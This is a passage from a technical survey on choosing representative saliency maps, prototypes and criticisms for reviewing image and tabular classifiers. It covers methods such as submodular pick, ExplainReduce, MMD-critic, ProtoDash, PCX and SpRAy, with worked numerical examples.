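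A recurring spurious feature loses much of its importance if the software doesn't treat it as the same feature on every map. A source tag that appears with weight 1 on 100 maps has an importance of 10 if the software treats it as one feature. If the software treats it as 100 unrelated patches, each has an importance of 1, the same as a patch that LIME highlighted once by accident. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing patches by their colours or other properties, but left the pick step for images to future work.

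Janušauskas (2019) followed this suggestion in *Vaizdų apdorojimui skirtų giliųjų neuroninių tinklų interpretavimas nuo modelio nepriklausomais metodais*, a master's thesis in Lithuanian. Janušauskas used LIME to explain a neural network's predictions for 200 everyday photographs, then clustered 1,275 important patches into 49 groups of similar colour. Each group served as one column of $W$. The first five picks contained patches from 21 groups, and the first 26 covered all 49.

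After that, every remaining photograph had a gain of zero, so the algorithm picked arbitrarily and might choose images with no important patches. Janušauskas proposed switching at this point to a score that also counts the weights of features already shown. The grouping was sensitive to the settings. Raising the minimum weight for a patch from 0.05 to 0.1 left only 470 patches, which the same clustering algorithm put into seven groups. Colour is also a poor guide to meaning. Grouping by colour would probably put the blue border that misled the aeroplane classifier in the same group as real sky, and the reviewer might see only the sky.

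The task has been easier for time series, such as heartbeat recordings. *L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) represents each local explanation as a set of events (rises, falls, peaks and troughs). A rise has a start time, a duration and a slope, so software can compare it with rises in other recordings. The method merges similar events into shared clusters, then applies submodular pick's importance formula and greedy selection to the clusters. Finally, it summarises the events from the chosen recordings, for example by giving the average start time and duration of a rise that counts towards a class.

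The user sets how readily the software merges events. When Mekonnen and colleagues varied this setting on six datasets, fidelity remained stable. However, they measured fidelity as the average fit of the local explanations to the classifier around each recording, which does not test whether the final summary describes the classifier well. Also, because the software matches events by time, a pattern that can occur anywhere in a recording may end up in several clusters.

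In *Finding Representative Interpretations on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Lam, Chu and colleagues group images instead of matching patches. They start from one image and look for the largest group of similar images that the network classifies by the same logic. To do this, they use the network's last layers, which divide their inputs into regions with flat boundaries. A greedy algorithm builds a set of these boundaries one at a time, choosing ones that exclude many images of other classes but few of the starting image's class. The remaining images share a class and a set of boundaries, and the software draws a saliency map for each.

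This method shows the reviewer how many other images one explanation stands for, which is part of what Dao and Lee had asked for. A reviewer who wants to understand the whole classifier still has to choose which images to start from. Lam and colleagues also found that ACE, an earlier method that finds concepts by clustering image segments, gave considerably different interpretations of similar images, because both the segmentation and the clustering are sensitive to small changes. The same weakness could affect any version of submodular pick that relies on grouped patches.

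*GnnXemplar* (2025), a method for classifiers of nodes in a graph (a set of items joined by links), also compares samples using the network's internal representation. It counts a node as covered when a chosen node is among its nearest neighbours in that representation. The method picks a fixed number of nodes greedily, with the same 63% guarantee.

### Explanations that predict other samples

Another way to choose explanations is to count how many samples each one accounts for, without comparing features. The linear model that LIME fits around one sample can make a prediction for any other sample with the same features. If that prediction agrees with the classifier's, the explanation is valid for that sample too. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) uses this test to reduce hundreds of local explanations to a few, called proxies.

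The method starts with $m$ local explanations $g_1,\dots,g_m$ and $n$ samples. It computes a loss matrix

$$L_{ij} = \ell\big(g_i(x_j),\,\hat y_j\big)$$

in which $\hat y_j$ is the classifier's output for sample $x_j$ and $\ell$ measures how far the explanation's prediction is from it. A row of small numbers belongs to an explanation that works for many samples. The user chooses the number of proxies $k$ and one of three objectives.

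The first objective maximises coverage, here the share of samples for which at least one proxy has a loss of no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$C(S,\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\Big|\big\{j:\min_{i\in S}L_{ij}\le\varepsilon\big\}\Big|$$

The second minimises the average loss when each sample uses its best proxy:

$$\mathcal{L}(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\min_{i\in S}L_{ij}$$

Maximising coverage treats a sample just outside the tolerance like one on which every proxy fails badly, whereas the average loss takes the size of the error into account. The third objective combines the two, with a parameter $\lambda$ that sets their relative weight and a baseline loss $\mathcal{L}_{base}$ for comparison:

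$$U(S)=\lambda\,C(S,\varepsilon)+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{\mathcal{L}_{base}-\mathcal{L}(S)}{\mathcal{L}_{base}}$$

All three objectives have diminishing returns if the second is written as a reduction in loss from a baseline, so greedy selection again achieves at least 63% of the best possible value. For the second objective, this guarantee applies to the reduction, not the loss itself.

Seppäläinen and colleagues compared greedy selection with the exact solution for choosing five out of 100 explanations, which can be done in about 75 million ways. Greedy selection reached 97% to 99% of the best average coverage on four datasets. Its loss on the training data was 1.25 to 2.1 times the lowest possible, but most of this difference disappeared on test data.

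The main experiments used twelve tabular datasets, six for classification and six for predicting a number, and the models included neural networks and random forests. On most datasets, five proxies reproduced the model's outputs on test data about as well as 500 local explanations, and sometimes better. The paper reports fidelity as a loss, which fell quickly with the first few proxies and then levelled off.

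In one case, the proxies could be checked against physical theory. A random forest had learned to tell whether jets (sprays of particles) in simulated collisions came from quarks or gluons. The method reduced 500 explanations to four linear models, whose weights agreed with the theory. For example, wide jets counted as evidence for gluons.

Seppäläinen and colleagues also compared ExplainReduce with submodular pick and two other methods. GLocalX merges local explanations written as if-then rules. The other method, by Li, Cummings and Mintz, uses integer programming, which finds the best combination of yes-or-no choices. It selects explanations so that many samples lie within a fixed distance of one of them while prediction errors remain low. ExplainReduce matched or exceeded the others on fidelity in nearly every case, although GLocalX did slightly better on one dataset. ExplainReduce and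 submodular pick took seconds, while the other two took hundreds or thousands of seconds. GLocalX and the integer programming method also work only for classification, and the latter needs a meaningful distance between samples.

The comparison with submodular pick somewhat favors ExplainReduce, which selects explanations that predict the model's outputs well, because fidelity measures how well they do this. Submodular pick instead selects samples that show a person different features. The ExplainReduce experiments had no human participants, so they do not show that a reviewer understands a model better after reading five proxies than after seeing five picked samples.

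The Adult dataset contains census records of 48,842 people, and the classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A single global explanation, a linear model fitted to all the data, had a lower average test loss than even the full set of local explanations. However, it brought only about 60% of the training samples within the error tolerance. The local explanations brought more samples within the tolerance and had a lower average training loss. These results suggest that a reviewer who wants an overall impression of this classifier could begin with one global explanation and then look at the samples where it fails.

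Five proxies can replace 500 explanations only if each explanation is valid well beyond its own sample. This condition fails for Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's concentric spheres, where an accurate linear explanation applies to almost no other data. With saliency maps for photographs, ExplainReduce also has the same problem as submodular pick, because a LIME model whose features are the patches of one photograph cannot make a prediction for another.

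### Named concepts as shared features

Describing images by named concepts, such as "harbour" or "forest", can give them common features. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) located 150 to 300 concepts in the internal representations of image classifiers using CLIP, a neural network trained to match images with captions. It then erased concepts from an image's representation and checked whether the prediction changed. Each explanation is a smallest set of concepts that is enough to preserve the prediction or, in a second version, whose removal changes it.

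A reviewer chooses a behaviour to explain, such as all the cats the classifier recognises correctly or all the lakes it mistakes for pasture. An explanation covers an image if it is one of the valid explanations for that image. The paper's measure, Maximum Coverage@K, is the largest number of the chosen images that $K$ explanations can cover. The researchers approximated this number by greedy selection. For each of the four behaviours they examined most closely, at most five explanations covered every image with at least one of the erasure methods, and at most ten did with the next best method.

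Most of the other explanations applied to only a few images each. Canizales and colleagues conclude that only a small subset needs human attention, but this does not follow if the reviewer is looking for rare flaws. The average number of explanations per image ranged from a handful to more than 10,000, depending on the behaviour and the algorithm. Full coverage means that the reviewer has seen one valid explanation for each image, so an explanation that involves a spurious feature may be among the thousands left out.

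Some of the most widely applicable explanations were strange. For correctly classified satellite images of annual crops, the top five explanations included the concepts "fairy" and "coal". For ships, one combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". The classifier may be using an irrelevant feature in these cases, or the direction in the representation that the researchers labelled "sausage" may correspond to something else. To find out, the reviewer has to look at the images as well as read the five or ten explanations.

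### Setting the budget and recognising failure

Greedy selection by coverage is a good choice when features mean the same thing in every sample, as words, table columns and well-tested concepts do, and when the reviewer wants to learn the classifier's main reasons from perhaps five or ten items. It is a poor choice for raw image patches. The software has to explain the samples before it can select any, so the method saves reviewing time but not computing time. In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes per image for one large network, or about 69 days for the 9,963 images of PASCAL VOC.

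Seppäläinen and colleagues found that a random subset of about 500 explanations was usually enough to choose good proxies from, which makes the computation manageable. But no selection method can include a strategy that is missing from the subset. A strategy that the classifier uses on 0.1% of samples has a 61% chance of being absent from 500 random ones.

A reviewer can decide how many explanations to pick by plotting coverage against the number of picks. In the example with ten maps, coverage is 67% with one map, 87% with two and 100% with three, so a fourth adds nothing. On real data the curve usually bends before it flattens, and a reviewer who needs only the main strategies can reasonably stop at the bend. Someone looking for flaws should go further, because the last few per cent of coverage can contain many rare features. With text, the software can list the words that no pick has shown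 yet. Reading a hundred words takes much less time than reviewing a hundred documents, and the reviewer can then check the documents that contain a suspicious word. With ExplainReduce, the reviewer can likewise look at the samples that no proxy predicts within the tolerance.

The shape of the curve can also show that the method is not working. If coverage rises by nearly the same amount with every pick, the explanations share few features, either because the classifier uses many separate reasons or because the software has failed to match features across samples. If the curve flattens after two or three picks, the features may be too broad, as when a clustering algorithm puts all the patches into seven colour groups. The reviewer can also check the picks by repeating the selection on a different random half of the data. Canizales and colleagues did this with the most frequent explanations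 for each behaviour and found that the top five mostly remained stable. If the two halves produce very different features, the picks depend on which samples were available and are not a reliable description of the whole classifier.

A curve that looks normal does not rule out failure. The picked maps are chosen to differ from one another, so their proportions do not show how often the classifier uses each strategy, and the rule of three does not apply. Finding nothing wrong in twenty picked maps sets no upper limit on how common a flaw could be. The reviewer also needs some randomly drawn maps to set that limit.

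## Choosing typical and exceptional samples

Maps picked for coverage show which features a classifier uses, but not which samples are typical and which are exceptions. Other methods select prototypes, a small set of samples that together resemble the whole dataset, and then criticisms, the samples that the prototypes represent badly. A prototype can be typical of the data or of a decision strategy. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduced MMD-critic, an algorithm that selects both prototypes and criticisms.

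### How MMD-critic works

MMD-critic needs a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that scores how similar two samples are. A common choice is

$$k(x,y)=\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$$

which equals 1 for identical samples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly it falls.

The algorithm compares the data with the prototypes through the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples. For $n$ samples $x_i$ and $m$ prototypes $z_j$, its square is

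$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,z_j)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,z_j)$$

The three terms are the average similarity within the data, twice the average similarity between data and prototypes, and the average similarity among the prototypes. The distance is therefore small when the prototypes lie close to many samples but not to one another. MMD-critic selects prototypes greedily, adding at each step the sample that reduces the distance most.

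Suppose six samples have a single feature, with values 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 12, and $\gamma=1$. Samples one unit apart then have a similarity of 0.37, samples two units apart 0.02, and samples four or more units apart practically 0. The first prototype is 2, in the middle of the largest group, which gives a squared distance of 0.65. Adding 1 would reduce it to 0.39, adding 12 to 0.27, and adding 7 or 8 to 0.21. The algorithm therefore adds 7 or 8, so each of the two groups has a prototype.

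To find criticisms, MMD-critic computes for every remaining sample the difference between its average similarity to the data and its average similarity to the prototypes:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}k(x,x_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}k(x,z_j)$$

| Sample | Average similarity to the data | Average similarity to the prototypes 2 and 7 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.184 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.231 | 0.184 | 0.047 |
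| 8 | 0.228 | 0.184 | 0.044 |
| 12 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.167 |

The criticism is 12, the sample with the largest absolute difference. When the user asks for several criticisms, the algorithm adds a term that rewards diversity, so that they don't all come from the same poorly represented part of the data.

Whether a sample counts as typical depends on the number of prototypes. With three prototypes instead of two, the algorithm would choose 2, 7 and 12, and the exception would become a prototype.

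Kim and colleagues proved the usual 63% guarantee for greedy selection, but only under strict conditions on the kernel. Jitkrittum (2017) lists these conditions in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, a set of seminar slides about the paper, and asks what happens when the number of samples, $n$, is very large. One condition limits the similarity of any two different samples to roughly $1/n^3$, which is one in a trillion for 10,000 samples. A kernel that strict would treat almost no two samples as alike. The guarantee may not hold for a more useful kernel.

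### Whether criticisms prevent over-generalisation

A person who sees only typical samples may conclude that all samples look like them. Kim and colleagues argue that prototypes alone are rarely enough for complex data and that people also need to see criticisms, which are samples the prototypes don't represent well. When they ran MMD-critic on photographs of two dog breeds, the prototypes were ordinary portraits, while the criticisms included dogs in motion, dogs in costumes and a black-and-white picture.

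They tested the idea in a pilot study, which Jitkrittum reproduces. Each question showed participants six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and asked them to assign a new photograph to one of the groups. The groups were shown in four ways, three of which used equal numbers of images.

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| All images (100 per species) | 56% | 1.86 |
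| Random images | 55% | 1.31 |
| Prototypes | 75% | 1.04 |
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |

Participants were no more accurate with all the images than with a small random sample, and they took longer. Prototypes improved accuracy and speed. When criticisms replaced some of the prototypes, accuracy rose by another 12.5 percentage points, but participants took about 20 seconds longer per question.

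The study had only four participants, each answering 18 scored questions, and accuracy varied widely within each condition. The difference between prototypes alone and prototypes with criticisms could easily be due to chance. A NIPS reviewer of *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (2016) noted that randomly chosen criticisms might have helped as much. Another objected that the paper never compared its criticisms with the output of existing outlier-detection methods. The task also tested people's understanding of groups of photographs, not of a classifier.

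A larger study tested prototypes but not criticisms. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asked two groups of 25 people to predict what a program would do in a car-racing game. People who saw automatically chosen prototypes predicted the program's failures better than people who saw no explanation, but they did not report more confidence. This is some evidence against the worry that typical examples only reassure people. The comparison group saw no examples, so the study does not show that prototypes are better than random samples.

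The case for criticisms therefore rests mostly on reasoning and one very small study. The reasoning is sound but limited. People can't learn about exceptions from samples chosen for being ordinary, but nobody knows how many criticisms a person needs to see before they stop over-generalising.

### Giving prototypes weights

MMD-critic treats all prototypes as equally important. In the example, the prototypes 2, 7 and 12 would each count for a third, although 2 stands for three samples and 12 only for itself. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, fix this by giving each prototype a weight $w_j$ that cannot be negative. Their algorithm chooses the prototypes and weights to maximise

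$$l(w)=w^{T}\mu-\tfrac12\,w^{T}Kw$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average similarity of sample $j$ to the data and $K$ holds the similarities between the candidate samples. The first term rewards weight on samples that resemble much of the data, and the second penalises weight on samples that resemble each other. At every step, ProtoDash adds the sample for which a little extra weight would raise the score fastest, then recalculates all the weights.

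On the six samples, ProtoDash also picks samples 2, 7 and 12, with weights of 0.289, 0.228 and 0.167. As proportions, these are 42%, 33% and 24%, while the three groups contain 50%, 33% and 17% of the samples. The weights rank the groups correctly but understate the largest one, because samples 1 and 3 are only partly similar to sample 2. A reviewer can get the actual shares by counting the samples closest to each prototype.

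Weights also make it simple to find criticisms, which can be the samples with the least weight or those farthest from the prototypes. In the example, both MMD-critic and ProtoDash would choose 12 as a criticism. A reviewer can also select more prototypes than the review budget allows and keep only those with the most weight. Gurumoorthy and colleagues found that this gave better results on handwritten digits.

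ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. Gurumoorthy and colleagues tested this with sets of handwritten digits in which one digit was more common than the rest. When the target set contained only that digit, almost all the prototypes ProtoDash chose from a mixed collection were examples of it, whereas MMD-critic chose the same prototypes whatever the target. A reviewer could use ProtoDash in this way to find training samples that resemble the classifier's mistakes.

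The number of prototypes after which the score barely improved ranged from 10 for each of 40 health questionnaires to about 200 for the digits and roughly 1.5 million for a retailer's customers. Gurumoorthy and colleagues used the retail prototypes to train a prediction model, so nobody had to look at them all. They showed the 100 with the largest weights to the retailer's experts, who reported that 83 of these customers had since joined the loyalty programme. A computer can therefore use the flattening of the score to decide when to stop adding prototypes, but by then there may be far more than a person could review.

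### Typical of the data or typical of the classifier

Prototypes depend on what the kernel compares. If it compares pixels or table columns, the prototypes summarise the dataset and do not depend on the classifier. In an example from *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), MMD-critic's criticisms for the aeroplanes in CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, included many planes on white backgrounds. The survey reasonably infers that most planes in the collection are in the sky. It also infers that the sky background is important for the plane class, but the photographs alone cannot show whether a classifier uses the sky.

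To summarise a classifier, the software has to compare samples by something the classifier computes. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, Karolczak (2025) measures the distance between two samples as the share of trees that do not place them together, so two samples placed together in one tree out of three have a distance of two thirds. For a neural network, the software can compare activations, the outputs of the network's internal units. Kim and colleagues compared the dog photographs this way, using an image network's representation.

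Activations show which features the network has detected, but not which ones affected the prediction. A network may detect a fence in a photograph of a wolf without using it as evidence for "wolf". Choosing prototypes of decision strategies therefore requires measuring how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

### Prototypes of decision strategies

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, use such a measure in a method called prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX). It starts from concept relevance, which is a score for how much one internal feature contributed to one prediction. The software runs layer-wise relevance propagation backwards from the class score but stops at an internal layer. There, it adds up the relevance of each channel (a unit that looks for the same pattern everywhere in the image) over all positions. If $R_{cuv}$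 is the relevance of channel $c$ at position $(u,v)$, the concept relevance is

$$\nu_c=\sum_{u,v}R_{cuv}$$

Dividing the scores by the sum of their absolute values turns them into percentages. Every image then has a list of numbers $\nu$ in which each position means the same thing from image to image, whereas patches of different photographs have no such shared meaning.

The method treats each channel as one concept, but the channels aren't labelled. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) introduced *concept relevance propagation*, which helps a person work out what a channel stands for. It passes relevance back through only one chosen channel, producing a saliency map for that concept. The reviewer also sees training images in which the concept was most relevant, and might conclude that the channel responds to feathers or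 water.

PCX then fits a Gaussian mixture to the lists $\nu$ of all training images in a class $k$. The mixture describes them as a few overlapping clusters:

$$p^k(\nu)=\sum_i\lambda_i^k\,\mathcal N(\nu;\mu_i^k,\Sigma_i^k)$$

Each cluster has a centre $\mu_i^k$, a covariance matrix $\Sigma_i^k$ that describes its spread and shape, and a share $\lambda_i^k$ of the class. The centre is the prototype. Since it is an average and not a real image, the reviewer sees the training image closest to it.

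To check a new prediction, the software finds the cluster under which its list $\nu$ is most likely, and subtracts the centre:

$$\Delta=\nu-\mu_i^k$$

A positive entry means the classifier relied on a concept more than usual, and a negative entry means it relied on the concept less. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of a flamingo whose nearest prototype is flamingos standing in water. Water contributed more than usual to this prediction, and the colour red contributed less. The software also computes $\log p^k(\nu)$, which is low when a prediction fits none of the class's clusters. A reviewer can sort predictions by this number and start with the lowest.

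#### How well it works

To test whether the clusters match real groups, Dreyer and colleagues took eight related species at a time, such as eight kinds of cat, and treated each species as a separate strategy. They measured coverage, here the share of held-out predictions that the software assigned to the right species. They also mixed in five other species and tested whether the software rated these as less likely.

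| Network | Coverage with relevances | Coverage with activations | Outlier score with relevances | Outlier score with activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 56% | 28% | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-18 | 67% | 40% | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 71% | 36% | 0.83 | 0.57 |

Guessing would give a coverage of 12.5% and an outlier score of 0.5. A score of 0.83 means that a randomly chosen outlier looks less typical than a randomly chosen ordinary prediction 83% of the time. The results are averages over layers, and the activation columns use each channel's maximum. The results support using relevances, but also imply that a reviewer who starts with the least likely predictions will meet many false alarms and miss some real exceptions.

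The software did better at recognising images from unrelated datasets. For networks trained on 200 bird species, it scored 0.98 on average, against 0.92 for a standard method based on the network's confidence. On two other datasets, a method called Energy did slightly better. This test is weaker evidence of how well the software finds hidden flaws, because images unrelated to birds are easier to recognise than a bird that the network has classified for the wrong reason.

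Dreyer and colleagues found that the most characteristic concept of the prototype for the ImageNet class "carton" was a grey watermark with Chinese writing that covered the whole image. Because this spurious feature was typical of the class, a reviewer who looked only at unusual predictions would probably have missed it. A separate cluster far from the prototype contained cats sitting in cartons, and the network used the cats as evidence for "carton". When Dreyer and colleagues increased the number of prototypes, one of them represented the cats in cartons. A reviewer therefore needs to see both typical and unusual predictions, and Kim and colleagues made the same argument for data.

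Other prototypes showed tigers labelled "tiger cat" and buses labelled "passenger car", a class meant for railway carriages. So many training images in the class "Windsor tie" had low resolution that the network learned to use blur as evidence for a tie.

Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, extended PCX to a network that finds cars in drone photographs of a flood. The four prototypes were white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and a mixed group of blurry cars, which made up 11% of the training samples. Heydari and colleagues suggest warning the user when a new prediction falls into the blurry group. In one test image, the network mistook a roof window for a white car, and the software flagged the prediction because the concept "white vehicle side windows" contributed more than usual. They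 give only this one example and do not report how often the software raises false alarms. They also conclude that the network had developed four strategies, but they had set the number of clusters to four themselves.

### How many to show

Dreyer and colleagues leave the automatic choice of the number of prototypes to future work. Using more prototypes improved coverage and outlier detection, but the prototypes changed more when fitted to different parts of the data. For the class "fireboat", a single prototype showed boats spraying water, and it took more prototypes to show that the network handled non-spraying boats separately.

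A practical approach is to start with one prototype per class, compare the classes, and then review four or eight prototypes for each class that matters or looks odd. Reviewing eight prototypes for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or 8,000 in total, would take about 49 hours at 22 seconds each, which is too long for most reviewers.

Prototypes are unlikely to reveal a very rare strategy. A strategy used for 1% of an average ImageNet class applies to about 12 training images, and Dreyer and colleagues warn that covariance estimates become unstable with few samples. Such images are more likely to turn up as criticisms or unlikely predictions. No study has established the best ratio of criticisms to prototypes, but roughly equal numbers are a reasonable start for finding flaws. For a quick impression of a class, one or two criticisms may be enough.

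The type of data also affects how many samples a person can take in. In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) point out that people grasp a photograph at once but have to read a table row value by value. They add that a row with 500 columns exceeds anyone's working memory. They recommend showing only a few related columns that together characterise a class, but note that methods for finding such groups in tables are still lacking.

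### Signs of a bad choice

Near-duplicate prototypes waste the reviewer's time. They can mean that the user has asked for too many prototypes or that the kernel is too narrow. If $\gamma$ were 100 in the example with six samples, every pair would have a similarity of practically 0, and the algorithm would have no basis for choosing between samples. A kernel that is too wide makes all samples look alike, so any choice scores well. Near-duplicates can also differ in a way the reviewer has not noticed. Comparing their concept relevances before merging them can reveal such a difference. For example, the classifier may have relied on the watermark in only one of two similar carton photographs.

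Prototypes can also be distinct but uninformative. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) asked 15 people to judge the image parts that two kinds of network had learned as prototypes. Only 27% of the parts from one and 20% from the other were fully useful for identifying the class. If a reviewer cannot say what the samples around a prototype have in common, the cluster may be an artefact. Repeating the selection on a random half of the data helps check for this too.

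Criticisms tend to include bad data because they are by definition unusual. *MARGIN* (2017), which presents another method for selecting criticisms, describes them as often being borderline cases, outliers and samples from sparsely populated regions. If all the criticisms are corrupt or mislabelled images, the reviewer learns something about the dataset but little about the classifier. The reviewer can set those images aside and select again, but should first check how many similar images there are and whether the classifier treats them differently. A single blurred photograph of a tie is probably just a bad file, but the network had learned a false rule from the many blurred ties in ImageNet.

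## Grouping saliency maps by decision strategy

If a classifier uses the same decision strategy on many images, the saliency maps of those images should look alike. A computer can sort the maps of a class into groups by similarity, and the reviewer can look at a few maps from each group. The groups also show which images belong together, the second thing Dao and Lee asked for. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced a method for this, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), and used it to find the four horse strategies and the blue border on the aeroplane photographs.

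### How SpRAy forms groups

SpRAy starts with the saliency maps of all the images in one class and shrinks them to a common size so it can compare them number by number. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided each map into a grid of 20 by 20 cells and added up the relevance in each cell, reducing each map to 400 numbers. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave much the same results.

The software then builds a graph with one point per map and links each map to its $k$ nearest neighbours, the maps most similar to it. The matrix $W$ records the links:

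$$w_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } j\text{, or } j \text{ among those of } i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Lapuschkin and colleagues link each of the $n$ maps to its $k=\log n$ nearest neighbours, so $k$ is about 6 for a class of 500 maps. A map never has fewer than $k$ links, but it can have more, because it may also be a nearest neighbour of maps that are not among its own $k$.

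Let $d_i$ be the number of links of map $i$, and let $D$ be the matrix with these numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is

$$L=D-W$$

To see why this matrix helps, give each map $i$ some number $x_i$. Then

$$x^{T}Lx=\sum_{\text{linked pairs}}(x_i-x_j)^2$$

Suppose the graph has two parts with no links between them. If every map in one part gets 1 and every map in the other gets 0, the sum is zero because no linked pair differs. An eigenvector of $L$ is a list of numbers $x$ that $L$ only rescales, so that $Lx=\lambda x$, and the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of unconnected parts.

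Groups of real maps usually have a few links between them, which makes the corresponding eigenvalues small instead of zero. The reviewer sorts the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and looks for a sudden jump, the eigenvalue gap. A jump after the third eigenvalue suggests three groups. To compare classes of different sizes, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of the Laplacian:

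$$L_{\text{sym}}=I-D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}$$

The software assigns maps to groups using the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one entry per map, and a clustering algorithm such as k-means groups the maps with similar entries. The reviewer then looks at a few maps from each group and decides whether they show a legitimate strategy, because the software cannot judge that.

### A worked example

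Suppose six horse maps, A to F, differ only in how much of their relevance falls on the source tag, and that $k=2$.

| Map | Relevance on the tag | Nearest neighbours | Entry in the second eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | B, C | 1.00 |
| B | 10% | A, C | 1.00 |
| C | 30% | B, D | 0.56 |
| D | 55% | E, F | −0.56 |
| E | 65% | D, F | −1.00 |
| F | 75% | E, D | −1.00 |

A, B and C all have links to one another, and so do D, E and F. One more link joins C to D. The Laplacian is

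$$L=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&-1&0&0&0\\-1&2&-1&0&0&0\\-1&-1&3&-1&0&0\\0&0&-1&3&-1&-1\\0&0&0&-1&2&-1\\0&0&0&-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The largest gap comes after the second, so there are two groups. The signs in the second eigenvector show which maps belong to which group.

If map C had 25% of its relevance on the tag instead of 30%, its nearest neighbours would be B and A. The link between C and D would disappear, and the eigenvalues would be 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Using the gap gives two groups at either percentage, but counting only the zeros would give one group at 30% and two at 25%.

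The method also has a minimum group size. Every map has at least $k$ links, so a group with no links to the rest must contain at least $k+1$ maps. With $k=6$, a strategy that appears in only six maps will always have links to maps that show something else. A smaller $k$ lowers this minimum but also makes large groups more likely to break up.

### Horses, boats and aeroplanes

The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps had clear gaps after the third and fourth. One group of maps marked the horse and rider, and another marked hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition. The other two groups marked the source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

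The neural network's horse maps and the photographs each formed a single connected group. Grouping the photographs alone would therefore not have revealed the tag groups, which came from how the Fisher vector classifier used the photographs. The classifiers' scores would not have revealed them either, because average precision on the horse class (how well a classifier ranks true horses above other images) was similar, at 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network.

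The maps are worth examining even when a classifier clearly performs better with a feature present, because it may not be using that feature. Both classifiers recognised horses more often in photographs with hurdles, but only the Fisher vector classifier's maps marked the hurdles. The network's maps marked the horse, often photographed from the front in mid-jump, and the rider's knees.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also ranked the 20 PASCAL VOC classes by their second eigenvalue, since a small value suggests separate groups. For the Fisher vector classifier, horses came first and boats second. The boat maps showed that the classifier recognised the water around the boats and counted parts of the boats as evidence against the class.

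For the neural network, the aeroplane class had unusually large gaps. The aeroplane photographs already split into planes in a blue sky and planes on the ground, but one small group of maps highlighted the padding at the top and bottom of the image. Filling this padding with random noise instead of copies of the outermost pixels lowered the network's aeroplane score more than any other method the researchers tried. Blue borders raised the aeroplane score of images without an aeroplane.

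Averaging the saliency maps for the aeroplane class would probably have hidden this strategy, because most of the network's relevance for aeroplanes lay on the aeroplanes themselves. With SpRAy, a person who looked at five maps from each of four groups in all 20 classes would review 400 maps. At 22 seconds each, this would take about two and a half hours, compared with 60 hours for the whole dataset.

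### Ranking a thousand classes

Comparing eigenvalues by eye is manageable for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, automated this step. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. Researchers use the name for classifiers that rely on spurious features.)

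Their software groups the maps of a class in several ways, for example with different numbers of groups. For each grouping, it compares the spread within the groups, $S^{(w)}$, with the spread between them, $S^{(b)}$:

$$S^{(w)}=\sum_{k}\sum_{i\in c_k}(x_i-\mu_k)(x_i-\mu_k)^T,\qquad S^{(b)}=\sum_{k}(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^T$$

Here $x_i$ holds the eigenvector entries of map $i$, $\mu_k$ is the average of group $c_k$, and $\mu$ is the average of all the maps. Fisher discriminant analysis finds the directions in which the groups are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group, and gives a separability score. The class's score $\tau$ is the average separability score over all the groupings. A high $\tau$ means some of the maps form tight groups far from the others.

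Anders and colleagues first tested the score on handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they coloured 20% of its images and trained a separate network. The maps separated well for six digits. In five of these cases, accuracy fell below 30% when the researchers coloured every test image, so the network had clearly learned to use the colour. SpRAy missed the network's use of colour for the digit 8. The score was close to zero, even though the network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8.

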